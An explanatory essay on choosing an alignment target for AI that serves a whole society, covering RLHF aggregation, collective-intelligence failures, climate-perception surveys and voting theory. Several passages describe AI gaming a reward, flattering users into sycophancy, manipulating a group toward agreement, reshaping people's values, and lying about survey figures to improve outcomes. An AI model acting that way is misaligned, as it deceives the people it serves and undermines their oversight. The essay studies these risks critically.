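# Aligning AI with a Whole Society: Aggregated Preferences, Deliberation and Failures of Collective Intelligence

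## What it means to align AI with a whole society

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. Much of that work assumes a single person or company whose goals count. But the most widely used AI assistants now talk with hundreds of millions of people, and their answers also affect people who never use them. Somebody therefore has to choose an alignment target, which is what the system should be faithful to. It could be a user's instructions, a population's preferences or a written set of principles. The choice is hardest when the people the system affects want different things from it.

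### One question, several answers

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to AI answers to political questions, such as whether abortion should be legal. They picked 20 disputed policy issues in the United States, took ten user questions on each from Reddit posts, and collected eight AI answers to every question. Five were the ordinary answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. GPT wrote the other three on instruction, with one for the policy, one against it, and one that gave a short paragraph to each side. Each of 7,434 people then stated their own position on four of the issues and rated one answer per issue. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

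People rated an answer that argued their own side about 0.75 on average, and one that argued the other side below 0.5. The two-sided answer got 0.68 from the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 from the more liberal side. On average, people therefore rated a balanced answer only slightly lower than one that argued their own side, but on abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer went from one-sided to balanced. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to dislike of seeing the other side at all. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers with the words "There are not two sides of this coin".

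An assistant built only to please its user would work out where the user stands on abortion and argue for that position, while one built for the public at large would do better to present both sides. The operator, the business that builds a product on the model, also has a say. The operator of a debate-training site wants one-sided speeches on demand, and a bank probably wants its customer-service bot to avoid the topic altogether.

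Developers have written rules for these conflicts. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the principles on which the company trains its Claude models, gives weight to instructions from operators and users, but considers only the interests of third parties, not their instructions. Claude is balanced on controversial topics by default, though operators may switch this off, for example for debate practice. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) applies the even-handed standard to the company's own platforms and lets customers who build on the model configure it to their own values, within its usage policy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users by authority, with objectivity as a default that only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI does not want its models to pursue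 the benefit of humanity on their own initiative, arguing that training a model to obey only the instructions it considers good for society would put the company in the position of settling moral questions for everybody.

Assistants handle the abortion question in very different ways. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six systems on five topics. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, then all asked the same question. On abortion, GPT agreed with whoever was asking, and Google's Gemma took no position with anyone. Claude took a position 35% of the time with strongly conservative users and almost never with anyone else, while Grok sided with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. All six readily agreed with the user about pineapple on pizza, so their reticence on abortion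 reflects a policy rather than an inability to take sides. Timoneda counts an answer that takes no position as a refusal, so the balanced answer that did well with Stray's raters would also count as one.

### Direct and social alignment

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) define two terms that describe this conflict. A system has *direct alignment* when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on others. (They use "operator" more broadly than Anthropic does, to mean whoever creates, runs and controls the system.) It has *social alignment* when its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects.

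Korinek and Balwit illustrate the difference between direct and social alignment with two examples. Ted builds a program to screen résumés and leaves race out of the data because he wants no racial bias. Names, addresses and schools act as proxies for race, so the program's choices are biased anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment because Ted got something he did not want. Mark builds a recommendation system to maximize engagement on a social network, learns that it sharply increases political polarization, and keeps using it. The system did what Mark wanted, so the failure is one of social alignment. In a second version of Mark's story, the polarization dismays him, and Korinek and Balwit class it as a failure of direct alignment. The software and its effects could be identical in both versions, since the classification depends on what Mark wants.

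The difference between the two kinds of alignment is the *externality*, an effect on other people that they did not agree to and are not compensated for. A socially aligned system can still have externalities. For example, a system that displaces some jobs may still be worth building if it creates enough value. The test is whether society, weighing everything, would choose that balance.

Society has no complete ranking of all the options and does not run the AI system itself. If it had such a ranking and ran the system, social alignment would reduce to direct alignment with society as the operator. People disagree, and no general method turns their separate rankings into one complete and consistent ranking. Korinek and Balwit therefore use a *partial ordering*, which leaves some pairs of options unranked. Suppose nearly everyone ranks option A above both B and C, but people split over B and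 C. A system that picks B when A is available violates social alignment, but the ordering does not rank B against C. Larger groups tend to agree on less, so the ordering leaves more pairs unranked for a nation than for a firm, and still more for humanity.

American abortion law falls in one of those gaps, but people who disagree on the law might still agree on what an assistant should say about abortion. On each of the 20 issues, Stray and colleagues found at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. This is modest approval, since 0.5 is the midpoint of the scale and 0.75 means plain agreement, and the survey participants were American and each read only one answer per issue. The result is still some evidence that a society can rank answers on a subject even when it cannot rank policies.

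Researchers also speak of *societal alignment*, which means making a system's behavior acceptable by the standards of everyone it affects. This differs slightly from Korinek and Balwit's emphasis on people's welfare, because people sometimes accept things that are bad for them.

### How people's views get into a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. At that stage, a model asked "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Developers then train it on examples of requests paired with good responses, and it starts to answer "Paris". Timoneda, who gives this account, puts the number of examples needed at about 13,000 in one case and 1,000 in another.

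The next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), matters most for society's preferences. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, typically four to nine, and human annotators rank them from best to worst. The developer uses these rankings to train a second model, the *reward model*, which learns to give any answer a score that stands in for the annotators' opinion. Then the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, one of its early models.

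Developers usually fit the scores with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the formula gives the chance that a rater prefers A as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that defends legal abortion and 40% prefer one that opposes it. The first answer scores about 0.4 points higher, and training pushes the model toward it. The gap would be the same if every rater were torn 60 to 40, so the score doesn't show whether the population is divided or undecided. In the position paper *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) mainly complain that disagreement between people disappears into a majority label or an average, or that developers filter it out of the data as noise. They credit RLHF with better behavior on ordinary requests but object to treating a high average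 preference score as proof of alignment.

Many people's views shape the model at several stages, but with very unequal influence. Millions of authors contribute the text from which the model first learns. A much smaller number of annotators make the comparisons, which work somewhat like votes. A still smaller group at the developer writes the guidelines that annotators follow, and, as Timoneda points out, writing them means deciding which political questions have a right answer and whose views deserve to be heard. Some developers now have a language model make part of the comparisons, which gives even more influence to whoever writes the guidelines. The procedure doesn't require any of these groups to resemble the public.

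### Preferences and judgments

An annotator who marks one answer as better may be expressing a *preference*, which is about what the annotator wants (a shorter answer, a warmer tone, lower taxes), or a *judgment*, which is about what the annotator thinks is true or right (that the climate is warming, that the death penalty is wrong). RLHF records both in the same way. Developers want judgments of quality, but raters tend to favor answers that agree with them, so the ratings partly reflect a preference for agreement. Models trained on these ratings learn to agree with users' stated beliefs, which researchers call sycophancy.

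Preferences and beliefs call for different treatment. If most people want shorter answers, that is a good reason to give them, but a false belief doesn't become true because most people hold it. For this reason, Stray and colleagues limited their study to questions of value, such as whether people favor carbon taxes, and excluded questions of fact, such as whether climate change is occurring. Moral opinions don't fit neatly into either category. Someone who thinks abortion should be illegal is usually making a claim about what is right rather than what would be pleasant, but no one can check that claim by measurement.

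There are also two ways to get from many views to one conclusion. *Aggregation* combines people's existing views by a rule, such as a vote or an average. *Deliberation* lets people exchange reasons and information first, which may change their views. The Collective Intelligence Project's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* proposes "alignment assemblies", a form of deliberation in which ordinary people discuss their needs, hopes and fears about AI and the organizers take the results to AI companies and policymakers. Many institutions use both methods, such as a jury that deliberates before it votes.

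### When groups do better or worse than their members

*Collective intelligence* is a group's ability to judge, decide and solve problems together. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) treats it as a matter of processing information scattered among the group's members. Two classic results show how a group can end up wiser or more foolish than any of its members.

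The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the first in 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two answers, one of which is correct, and decides by majority. Each member is right with the same probability, a little better than a coin toss, and their errors are independent of one another. Condorcet's jury theorem is that the majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and that its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With members who are each right 60% of the time, a group of three gets the answer right about 65% of the time and a group of 11 about 75%. For 101 people the figure is

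$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{101-k}\approx 0.98.$$

No member knows more than before, but the majority is wrong only when 51 or more people get the same question wrong, which is rare when their errors are independent.

The result fails if either condition fails. If each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 people is right about 2% of the time. Loss of independence is harder to notice. If all 101 people repeat what they read in one newspaper that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time. If they are split evenly among five such newspapers whose errors are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time, the same as for a group of five. Diversity helps because people with different knowledge and ways of thinking are less likely to make the same mistake. Yang and Sandberg report that diverse groups outperformed homogeneous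 ones in laboratory experiments, computer models and real problem-solving, but that conformity tends to erode diversity. The theorem applies only to judgments that have a correct answer, so it does not cover votes on what people want.

The second result comes from experiments on *hidden profiles*, in which a group holds the facts that point to the best option but no member holds enough of them. For example, three people might be choosing between two job candidates. Candidate A has six strengths and candidate B has four. Everyone knows all of B's strengths, but each person knows only two of A's, with no overlap. Each member therefore starts out thinking B is ahead by four to two, although their combined information puts A ahead by six to four.

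The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus ran an experiment on this pattern in 1985, asking groups of students to choose a student-body president. When every member had all the facts, more than four groups in five chose the best candidate. When the experimenters split the same facts among the members, fewer than one in four did, although the members could talk freely. Groups spend much of their discussion on what everybody already knows, partly because more people can bring it up. Members who arrive with a favorite also give less weight to facts against it.

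This is a clear example of a *failure of collective intelligence*, in which a group reaches a worse judgment or outcome than its members' information or interests would allow. Overfishing is an example involving interests, because each crew gains by catching more but all of them lose when the stock collapses. The two classic results also lead to conflicting practical advice. Condorcet's voters do best when they do not copy one another, whereas a group with a hidden profile can succeed only if its members talk. Yang and Sandberg find some experiments in which social influence improved a group's performance and others in which it did harm. They suggest that the outcome depends on factors such as how many members rely on others' opinions and who is connected to whom.

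### Three candidate targets

An AI system that serves a whole society could follow people's *aggregated preferences*. Its developer would ask many people what they want from it, combine the replies by a rule and train the system to fit the result. The system could follow the *conclusions a group reaches after deliberating*, once its members have heard the facts and one another's reasons. Or it could help *repair failures of collective intelligence*, so that groups judge and decide as well as their members' knowledge and interests allow.

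## The argument for aiming AI at failures of collective intelligence

Few people want overfished seas, uncontrolled pandemics or nuclear war, but societies struggle to prevent them. The case for aiming AI at failures of collective intelligence starts from that observation:

1. Many large social problems persist although almost nobody wants them.
2. They persist because groups judge or coordinate badly.
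3. AI that repaired these failures would serve people better, by their own standards, than AI that satisfies their present preferences.
4. Developers should therefore aim AI at the repair.

No single author makes the argument in quite this form, but several make parts of it. Raymond Douglas (2025), in *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, applies the reasoning to human extinction. He argues that since almost nobody wants the world to end, people will end it only if they are too bad at acting together, steering their institutions and working out what is true. He thinks a society good enough at these things could largely stop endangering itself, that AI could help it get there, and that this work might even deserve priority over technical alignment. One commenter doubted that any level of ability would be enough permanently, and Douglas settled for a tipping point after which society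 can keep solving new problems as they come up.

Yang and Sandberg argue more generally that the danger from pandemics, nuclear war and other global catastrophes depends on how well human groups perform. They compare society to a tightrope walker, who can try to prevent each gust of wind or carry a long pole that helps against all of them. They also think the term "coordination problem" is too narrow. The game-theory models behind it usually have few types of players and fixed rules, and these models draw attention to disasters and away from what groups can do better than any of their members. Yang and Sandberg are writing about human groups, and the proposal to use AI to improve them comes from Douglas. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, add a reason for urgency. They expect advanced AI to remove the delays and frictions that have so far let societies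 survive with inconsistent values and rules.

The first two premises are weaker than they look. A problem that nobody wants can result from things that most people do want. Almost nobody wants a hotter climate, for example, but many people want cheap flights. Bad outcomes can also come from ignorance. When manufacturers began putting chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators around 1930, nobody knew that these gases would damage the ozone layer, so the early damage doesn't count as a failure of collective intelligence. Continuing to use them after chemists had worked out the danger in the 1970s might.

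Some writers on AI safety reach a similar conclusion by thinking about power. They contrast *intent alignment*, in which a system does what its user or owner intends, with alignment to a society's values. If every owner has a powerful and obedient AI, conflicts between owners will continue, with better weapons. And if obedient systems were invented first, their owners would gain power and have a reason to resist any later scheme that took it away. These writers would have AI follow the values that a society settles through democratic deliberation and its courts, with humans alone running both. This differs from repairing failures of collective intelligence, because legislatures and courts are groups that can also fail, and an AI that faithfully followed a legislature would follow its mistakes too.

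### Ten people with ten dollars

A small example shows how good advice to individuals can add up to a bad result. Ten people have $10 each, and each can keep the money or put it into a common pot. An organizer triples the pot and divides it equally among all ten, including those who put in nothing. If one person contributes $c$ dollars and the group contributes $C$ in total, that person ends with

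$$10 - c + \frac{3C}{10}.$$

Each dollar in the pot therefore returns 30 cents to the person who gave it and $2.70 to the other nine together.

| People who contribute $10 | Each contributor ends with | Everyone else ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $10 |
| 1 | $3 | $13 |
| 5 | $15 | $25 |
| 9 | $27 | $37 |
| 10 | $30 | – |

If each person has an AI assistant that serves only that person, all ten assistants will advise keeping the money, because a client ends up $7 richer by keeping it than by contributing it, whatever the others do. Everyone then ends with $10, although full contribution would have given everyone $30. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, each assistant has direct alignment, but the ten together lack social alignment. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes the general point that alignment does not compose, meaning that a collection of aligned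 systems need not be aligned as a collection.

Whether the example favors repair over preferences depends on what the developer asks people. If a developer asked the ten clients to rate advice about their own $10, they would favor advice to keep it. If the developer asked them to choose between a world where everyone contributes and one where nobody does, all ten would choose the $30. RLHF mostly collects the first kind of rating, on one answer to one user at a time. A developer who asked about group outcomes could get the right result here from aggregated preferences alone.

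An assistant can also help the group without abandoning its client. It would serve the client badly by advising them to contribute and hope that others do too, since a lone contributor ends with $3. But it could propose a pledge that takes effect only if all ten people sign. A purely self-interested client should sign, because they lose nothing if someone else refuses and end with $30 instead of $10 if everyone signs.

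A pledge that everyone must sign won't work for a city or a planet, because somebody always refuses. If the pledge instead takes effect once nine of the ten have signed, each person would like to be the one who stays out and gets $37. Governments deal with this by taxing people, which no AI assistant has the authority to do. Much of the solution is therefore to change the rules people act under. Researchers have trained AI to improve cooperation in such games, but somebody still has to adopt the rules.

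### What makes an outcome a failure

People use the word "failure" for three situations that need separate treatment. A group may be *wrong about a fact*, as when a committee hires the weaker candidate because nobody mentioned the other one's strengths. It may *miss a shared gain*, an outcome that all its members prefer to the one they got. Or its members may have *conflicting values*, so that any decision leaves some of them worse off by their own standards.

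A group's factual errors can be judged against the facts, and its missed gains against the members' own rankings. Members who learn the relevant fact can agree that they were mistaken, and all ten people in the example can look at the table and agree that they should have done better. Neither judgment requires an outsider to tell them what to value.

There is no such standard when values conflict. Douglas gives an example from AI policy. Some people would accept a substantial risk from misaligned AI in return for faster medical research, because otherwise they or their families may die before the cures arrive. Others would not. Both sides can know the same facts and reason perfectly well, and no decision about the speed of AI development will suit them both, so better reasoning may not settle the dispute. The losing side may call the result a failure, but only in the sense that the decision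 went against its values.

In an earlier forum post, Yang is more hopeful about people who want different things. She describes a school of fish in which each fish senses its own surroundings and prefers its own direction, yet the school responds to a much wider area than any fish can sense. She argues that differences become a strength when combined in the right way. But the fish prefer different directions mainly because they have different information. They all want to find food and avoid predators. People who disagree about abortion have no comparable shared aim that pooling their information would help them reach.

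Even when everyone can gain, there is usually a conflict over how to divide the gain. The tripled pot holds $300, which can be divided in many ways that leave all ten people with more than $10. They can agree that $10 each is a failure and still argue about whether the person who proposed the pledge deserves a larger share. Climate policy mixes all three situations. How much a ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet is a matter of fact, most countries would probably gain from joint cuts, and how much people should give up today for the people of 2100 is a question of value.

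### What people believe about other people's climate views

Public support for climate action has become a standard example of a repairable failure. Psychologists call it *pluralistic ignorance* when most members of a group hold a view but wrongly think that most others don't. Altiorem's *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* summarizes a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. In the survey, 69% said they would contribute 1% of their income to fight global warming, but on average respondents guessed that only 43% of their fellow citizens would. The news outlet ICT reports that the gap reached 40 points in some countries. Officials seem no better informed, since delegates to the UN Environment Assembly estimated the share willing to contribute at 37%, according to e-mc2.gr's *Underestimating support for climate action limits political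 decision making, study says*.

In this account, people miss a shared gain because they are mistaken about a fact. Many people cooperate if they expect others to, so they hold back when they underestimate how many others are willing. The survey gives this some support. For each additional percentage point of their fellow citizens that people believed to be willing, they were 0.46 percentage points more likely to be willing themselves. If the belief caused the willingness, closing the 26-point gap would raise willingness by about 12 points. But the causation could run the other way, because people who care about the climate may assume that others do too.

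Newer figures look more striking, but they are weaker evidence that people misjudge one another than the earlier survey, which asked people to guess a percentage. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Alone together* (2026) draws on more than 143,000 interviews in 140 countries and territories during 2025. In high-income countries, 49% of people called climate change a very serious threat to their country, but only 20% thought that most others would say so. Gallup's *Wealthy Nations Don't See Their Own Climate Anxiety* gives 51% and 10% for the United States, and a difference of at most five points in every other income group. The 20% and 10% are the shares of people who think a majority sees a very serious threat, not estimates of how many people do. With the true share at 51%, an American who says that most people don't see such a threat is only slightly wrong, and the high-income figure of 49%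 isn't a majority.

Both surveys also rely on what people say about themselves. Our World in Data cautions that promising some of your income is not the same as giving it, and experiments in Germany and the United States support this. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes the experiments, in which Kevin Tiede and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 people. In one survey, 37% said they were willing to give 1% of their household income to the environmental charity WWF, but only 4% did when given the chance. Participants guessed that 34% were willing and that 23% actually donated, so they were nearly right about other people's attitudes but far too optimistic about their behavior. Across a range of policies and habits, they underestimated how common the common ones were and overestimated the rare ones. This suggests that much of the well-known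 perception gap arises because people are generally bad at estimating percentages.

The researchers also tested the remedy by telling some participants that 68% of people were willing to contribute, telling others that 4% had actually donated, and telling a control group nothing. People who heard the 68% figure said they were more willing to give, but the researchers found no clear effect on donations in any group.

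This is a serious problem for the view that misperception holds back climate action, but less so for the idea that people are missing out on a shared gain. Someone who donates alone is like the lone contributor who ends with $3, and learning that others are willing doesn't change that. The same person might sincerely vote for a tax that binds everyone. Lloyd's Register Foundation reports that correcting people's beliefs raises support for climate policy in the short term, but that researchers have hardly tested how long the change in behavior lasts. Tiede himself warns that participants might have given more with extra time and a choice of charity. An AI system that told people the truth about one another's views would be useful, but nobody has shown that it would lead to much action.

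### Rival targets

Other proposals also try to improve on people's present preferences. The oldest is *coherent extrapolated volition*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. The AI would work out what humanity would collectively want if people were more rational, more knowledgeable and more united, and act on that. "Coherent" refers to the parts of the answer that these improved people would agree on. Extrapolation would remove mistakes about facts, and people who thought clearly together would presumably stop missing gains that all of them want. Some conflicts of value might also disappear, if they rest on hidden errors. But nobody can observe what an improved humanity would want, so a developer who claimed to have computed it would be hard to refute, whereas anybody can check whether ten people ended with $10 or $30.

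Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, would drop preferences as the foundation of alignment. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, sometimes on the spot, so a preference score omits the reasons and values, which matter most. The sum of many people's scores may also fail to track anyone's welfare, and people can gain by misreporting what they want. They propose that each AI system follow norms suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those norms. No single system would then have to serve the preferences of humanity as a whole. The conference talk *Alignment is social* supports a similar view with the example of human societies, which make people good neighbors by using formal and informal institutions to settle which behavior is acceptable,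 rather than by giving everyone the same preferences or averaging them.

Negotiated norms could handle the ten-dollar problem. The parties might agree that an assistant should put its client first but must mention any joint arrangement that would leave everyone better off. Negotiated norms could also help with conflicts of value, because people who disagree about abortion can still agree on how a chatbot should discuss it. But a negotiation is itself a group decision. The negotiators may fail to share what they know, and a party that has less to lose by walking away will get better terms. So anyone who wants negotiation to produce good norms also has a reason to want better collective intelligence.

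Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, propose aligning AI systems and institutions together, using "thick models of value". Philosophers call a concept thick when it both describes and evaluates. A listener who hears that an act was "cruel" learns what it was like as well as that it was bad, but would learn almost nothing from "dispreferred". Of the rival proposals, this one comes closest to repairing failures of collective intelligence, because it tries to fix institutions as well as AI systems. In the ten-dollar game, the fault may lie with the payment rule rather than with the people or their assistants. Aligning institutions is a much larger task, however, because developers can retrain an assistant but have no authority to rewrite a tax code.

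Kazeev and Phan (2026), in the position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that the problem lies in the preferences themselves, because even consistent and locally respectable ones often help keep a society poor, corrupt or unhappy. They would hold AI to minimum standards that local opinion cannot lower. The objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem. Factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how the system may pursue it. By lawfulness they mean support for predictable rules that apply equally to everyone, not approval of every statute. For example, a model may help write a sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. Beyond these minimum standards, it should adapt freely to local language and customs and to real trade-offs such as growth against conservation.

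Kazeev and Phan's best example is corruption. They cite surveys in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable, and 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery or connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. They regard such attitudes as sensible adaptations to bad institutions. If jobs go to people with connections, a person without them is foolish not to look for some. An AI that helped everyone do so would entrench the system. As in the ten-dollar game, each person's best move contributes to a result that most of them dislike. The survey evidence is weaker than Kazeev and Phan suggest, because the Europeans were describing how their societies work, and a person can report that bribery is common without liking it.

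The four requirements also achieve less than Kazeev and Phan intend. They want this floor to stop AI from endorsing some widely held values, such as caste segregation. But they treat a question as a legitimate trade-off when no external benchmark settles it and neither side violates the floor, and they say that gender roles have no external benchmark. An accurate, honest, competent and lawful system could apparently adapt to traditional gender roles, which they seem not to want. The floor also would not help the ten people with $10. Kazeev and Phan measure competence by the user's own goal, so ten assistants could meet every requirement and still advise their users to keep the money.

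### Who gave them the right?

Kazeev and Phan address the objection that their floor lacks democratic legitimacy. Aggregating preferences at least lets people take part, and norms that a public has negotiated have an authority that principles from a research paper lack. They reply that agreement doesn't make a norm correct, since majorities have often endorsed discrimination. They add that present practice is hardly democratic either, because a model "aligned to aggregate preference" follows the preferences of whichever people were recruited within the annotation budget. A written floor would be easier to see and dispute, and they want developers to publish each version with reasons and let affected communities challenge it.

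The reply works well against RLHF. But it doesn't answer the objection about who decides, because a company that publishes its principles and invites complaints still makes the decisions. The problem is smaller for accuracy, since people who distrust a company can check its claims about vaccines themselves. It becomes severe when someone has to decide which local customs are floor violations and which are legitimate trade-offs.

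Repairing failures of collective intelligence raises the same question, since somebody has to diagnose the failure, and the three situations can be hard to tell apart. A voter who opposes a carbon tax may be wrong about the climate, may fear that other countries won't act, or may care more about this year's heating bill. Each calls for a different response, and only the first two are failures. People on the other side have an incentive to say that the voter is misinformed. The climate surveys show that even experts acting in good faith make mistakes here. Many of them diagnosed a misperception and expected that correcting it would lead to action, but when Tiede and colleagues corrected it, donations didn't change.

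Douglas calls a version of this difficulty a "civilizational alignment problem". Stronger institutions could prevent more disasters, but they would also need stronger democratic oversight, and societies are not especially good at holding powerful institutions accountable. A commenter on his post suggested that AI might also produce a few factions that are well coordinated and peaceful internally, but each wrong about something important and hostile to the others. Each faction would then have better collective intelligence than before, while society as a whole would have less.

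### From a list of failures to an instruction

A developer who accepts the diagnosis still has to tell the model what to do. If the captain of a fishing boat asks an assistant how to catch more cod from a stock that is close to collapse, the instruction "repair overfishing" doesn't specify whether the assistant should answer, refuse, mention the state of the stock or suggest a campaign for quotas. A captain who is the only one to fish less loses money, just as the lone contributor does. The right remedy also depends on the failure, since Condorcet's voters need to judge independently and a group with a hidden profile needs to talk. Kazeev and Phan's floor has an advantage here, because "do not invent a testimonial" is an instruction a model can follow.

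The developer might instead skip the instructions and reward the system whenever a measure of group performance goes up. The risk is *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people or machines optimize it. In research that Großmann reviews, optimizing a learned reward more strongly first improved results, as judged by a more trusted standard, and then made them worse.

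Many measures of group performance would fail in the same way. Yang and Sandberg report that groups do better when members speak for roughly equal amounts of time. An AI chair rewarded for equal speaking time could interrupt the one person who knows about a reactor leak to give others a turn. Rewarding agreement would be worse, because the system could reach agreement by wearing down the minority. Großmann uses the term *performative target shift* for cases where an AI system changes the values by which people will later judge it. A system could then resolve a conflict of values by changing what one side wants, and everyone would afterwards report being satisfied.

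Some measures are harder to game. Kazeev and Phan point out that an AI can flatter a human rater but not an outcome. *Proper scoring rules* for forecasts give a forecaster the best expected score for reporting an honest probability. If an assistant helps a town's planning board predict next year's school enrollment, its persuasiveness won't change how many children enroll. This protection is strongest when a group may be wrong about a fact, and there is no comparable rule for scoring a town's welfare.

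Optimizing outcomes also brings paternalism. As Kazeev and Phan observe, a system rewarded for good results will find that lies can produce them. Inflated confidence in a treatment can make patients more likely to take it, and overstated encouragement may get a runner through marathon training. The same can happen to a whole society. People who heard that 68% of others were willing to donate became more willing themselves, so a system rewarded for raising climate support would have a reason to claim that 90% were willing. Kazeev and Phan treat honesty as a limit on what the system may do, so that no benefit, however large, can justify a lie. Any attempt to repair failures of collective intelligence needs such a limit, because otherwise the system could give people a good result by making them worse judges of their own situation.

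### A training objective or a test of success

These objections mostly count against using failures of collective intelligence as a *training objective*, where the system earns rewards for improving a group's results. A developer could also use those failures as a *test of success*. The developer would train the model on rules of conduct, such as telling the truth, pointing out facts a discussion has missed and mentioning arrangements that would benefit everyone, then check whether groups that use the model do better than similar groups without it.

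The student-president experiment suggests one form such a test could take. With a useful assistant, groups whose members each hold only some of the facts should choose the best candidate nearly as often as fully informed groups, on problems that were not used to train the assistant. In the ten-dollar game, the test would be how far average earnings rise from $10 toward $30. Passing is better evidence of success if the model learned to be helpful in general than if it practiced on the test.

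Such tests have to involve groups, because tests of single models can miss the problem. Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models that Anthropic had trained on its constitution. Organizations of several such models met business goals more effectively than single models but did worse on ethical criteria. He also warns that outcomes can be bad for reasons unrelated to the model, so testers need to set their standard in advance.

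Testing can also gradually stop being separate from training. If a developer builds 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best group scores, the test has become a slow form of training, and Goodhart's law applies again. New test problems and outside testers would help, but they would require extra resources.

A test of this kind can score a group's factual judgments and how well it finds shared gains. It can't score a disagreement about abortion among ten people, because there is no right answer to measure against and no law they all prefer. The developer still has to decide whose views count and how to combine them.

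## What the mathematics of voting says about aggregating preferences

The obvious way to combine people's views is to let them vote. With two options, the one with more supporters wins, and few people object to that rule. Serious difficulties arise when there are three or more options. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of rules that turn individual preferences into collective decisions, grew out of these difficulties.

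### Majorities that go in a circle

Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem, also showed how majority rule can fail. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara must decide how an AI assistant responds when someone asks whether abortion should be legal. It can argue for legal abortion, present both sides or decline to answer.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Argue | Both sides | Decline |
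| Ben | Both sides | Decline | Argue |
| Cara | Decline | Argue | Both sides |

Ann and Cara prefer arguing to presenting both sides. Ann and Ben prefer presenting both sides to declining. Ben and Cara prefer declining to arguing. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majorities form a *Condorcet cycle*, so whatever the assistant does, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative. If they vote on two options and then put the winner up against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

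A reward model can't represent a cycle because it gives each answer a single score, and if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C. The scores that best fit these three people's preferences are all equal, even though each pairwise vote is two to one.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a cleverer rule could avoid such trouble. He considered rules that take every voter's ranking of three or more options and return one ranking for the group. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, list the conditions he set:

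- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and it always returns a complete ranking without cycles.
- If everyone ranks A above B, so does the group. This is *unanimity*.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B, and not on where anyone puts C. This is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

Arrow proved that the only rules meeting all three conditions are dictatorships, in which the group ranks A above B whenever one particular person does. Majority rule breaks the first condition because it can produce a cycle.

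Arrow's theorem shows that every non-dictatorial voting rule must break another of the theorem's conditions for at least some combination of rankings, but not how often that happens or how much harm it does. According to Conitzer and colleagues, later research usually concludes that the condition to give up is independence, so that the order of A and B can depend partly on other options. Majority voting also avoids cycles when people's rankings follow some patterns. For example, if everyone has a favorite tax rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it, the median voter's favorite beats every other rate by a majority. A rule can also use more than rankings, such as how much each person would gain, provided that gains can be compared between people.

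*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem and a theorem by Amartya Sen to RLHF. Sen showed that if a rule handles all possible preferences and respects unanimity, it cannot give even two people the final say over one private matter each. The conflict arises because people have preferences about each other's private matters, such as what other people's AI assistants tell them.

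### Voters who misreport

Arrow took the rankings as given, but people can lie about what they want. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost every voting rule sometimes rewards lying. Economists call a rule *strategyproof* if nobody can ever get a result they like better by submitting a false ranking. If a strategyproof rule picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, and at least three options can win, the rule is a dictatorship.

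Manipulation may still be hard in practice, since a voter usually has to know roughly how the others will vote. Paid annotators also have little reason to try, because most gain nothing from a particular answer. That would change if a public vote determined what an assistant said about abortion, since campaign groups could tell their supporters how to fill in the ballot.

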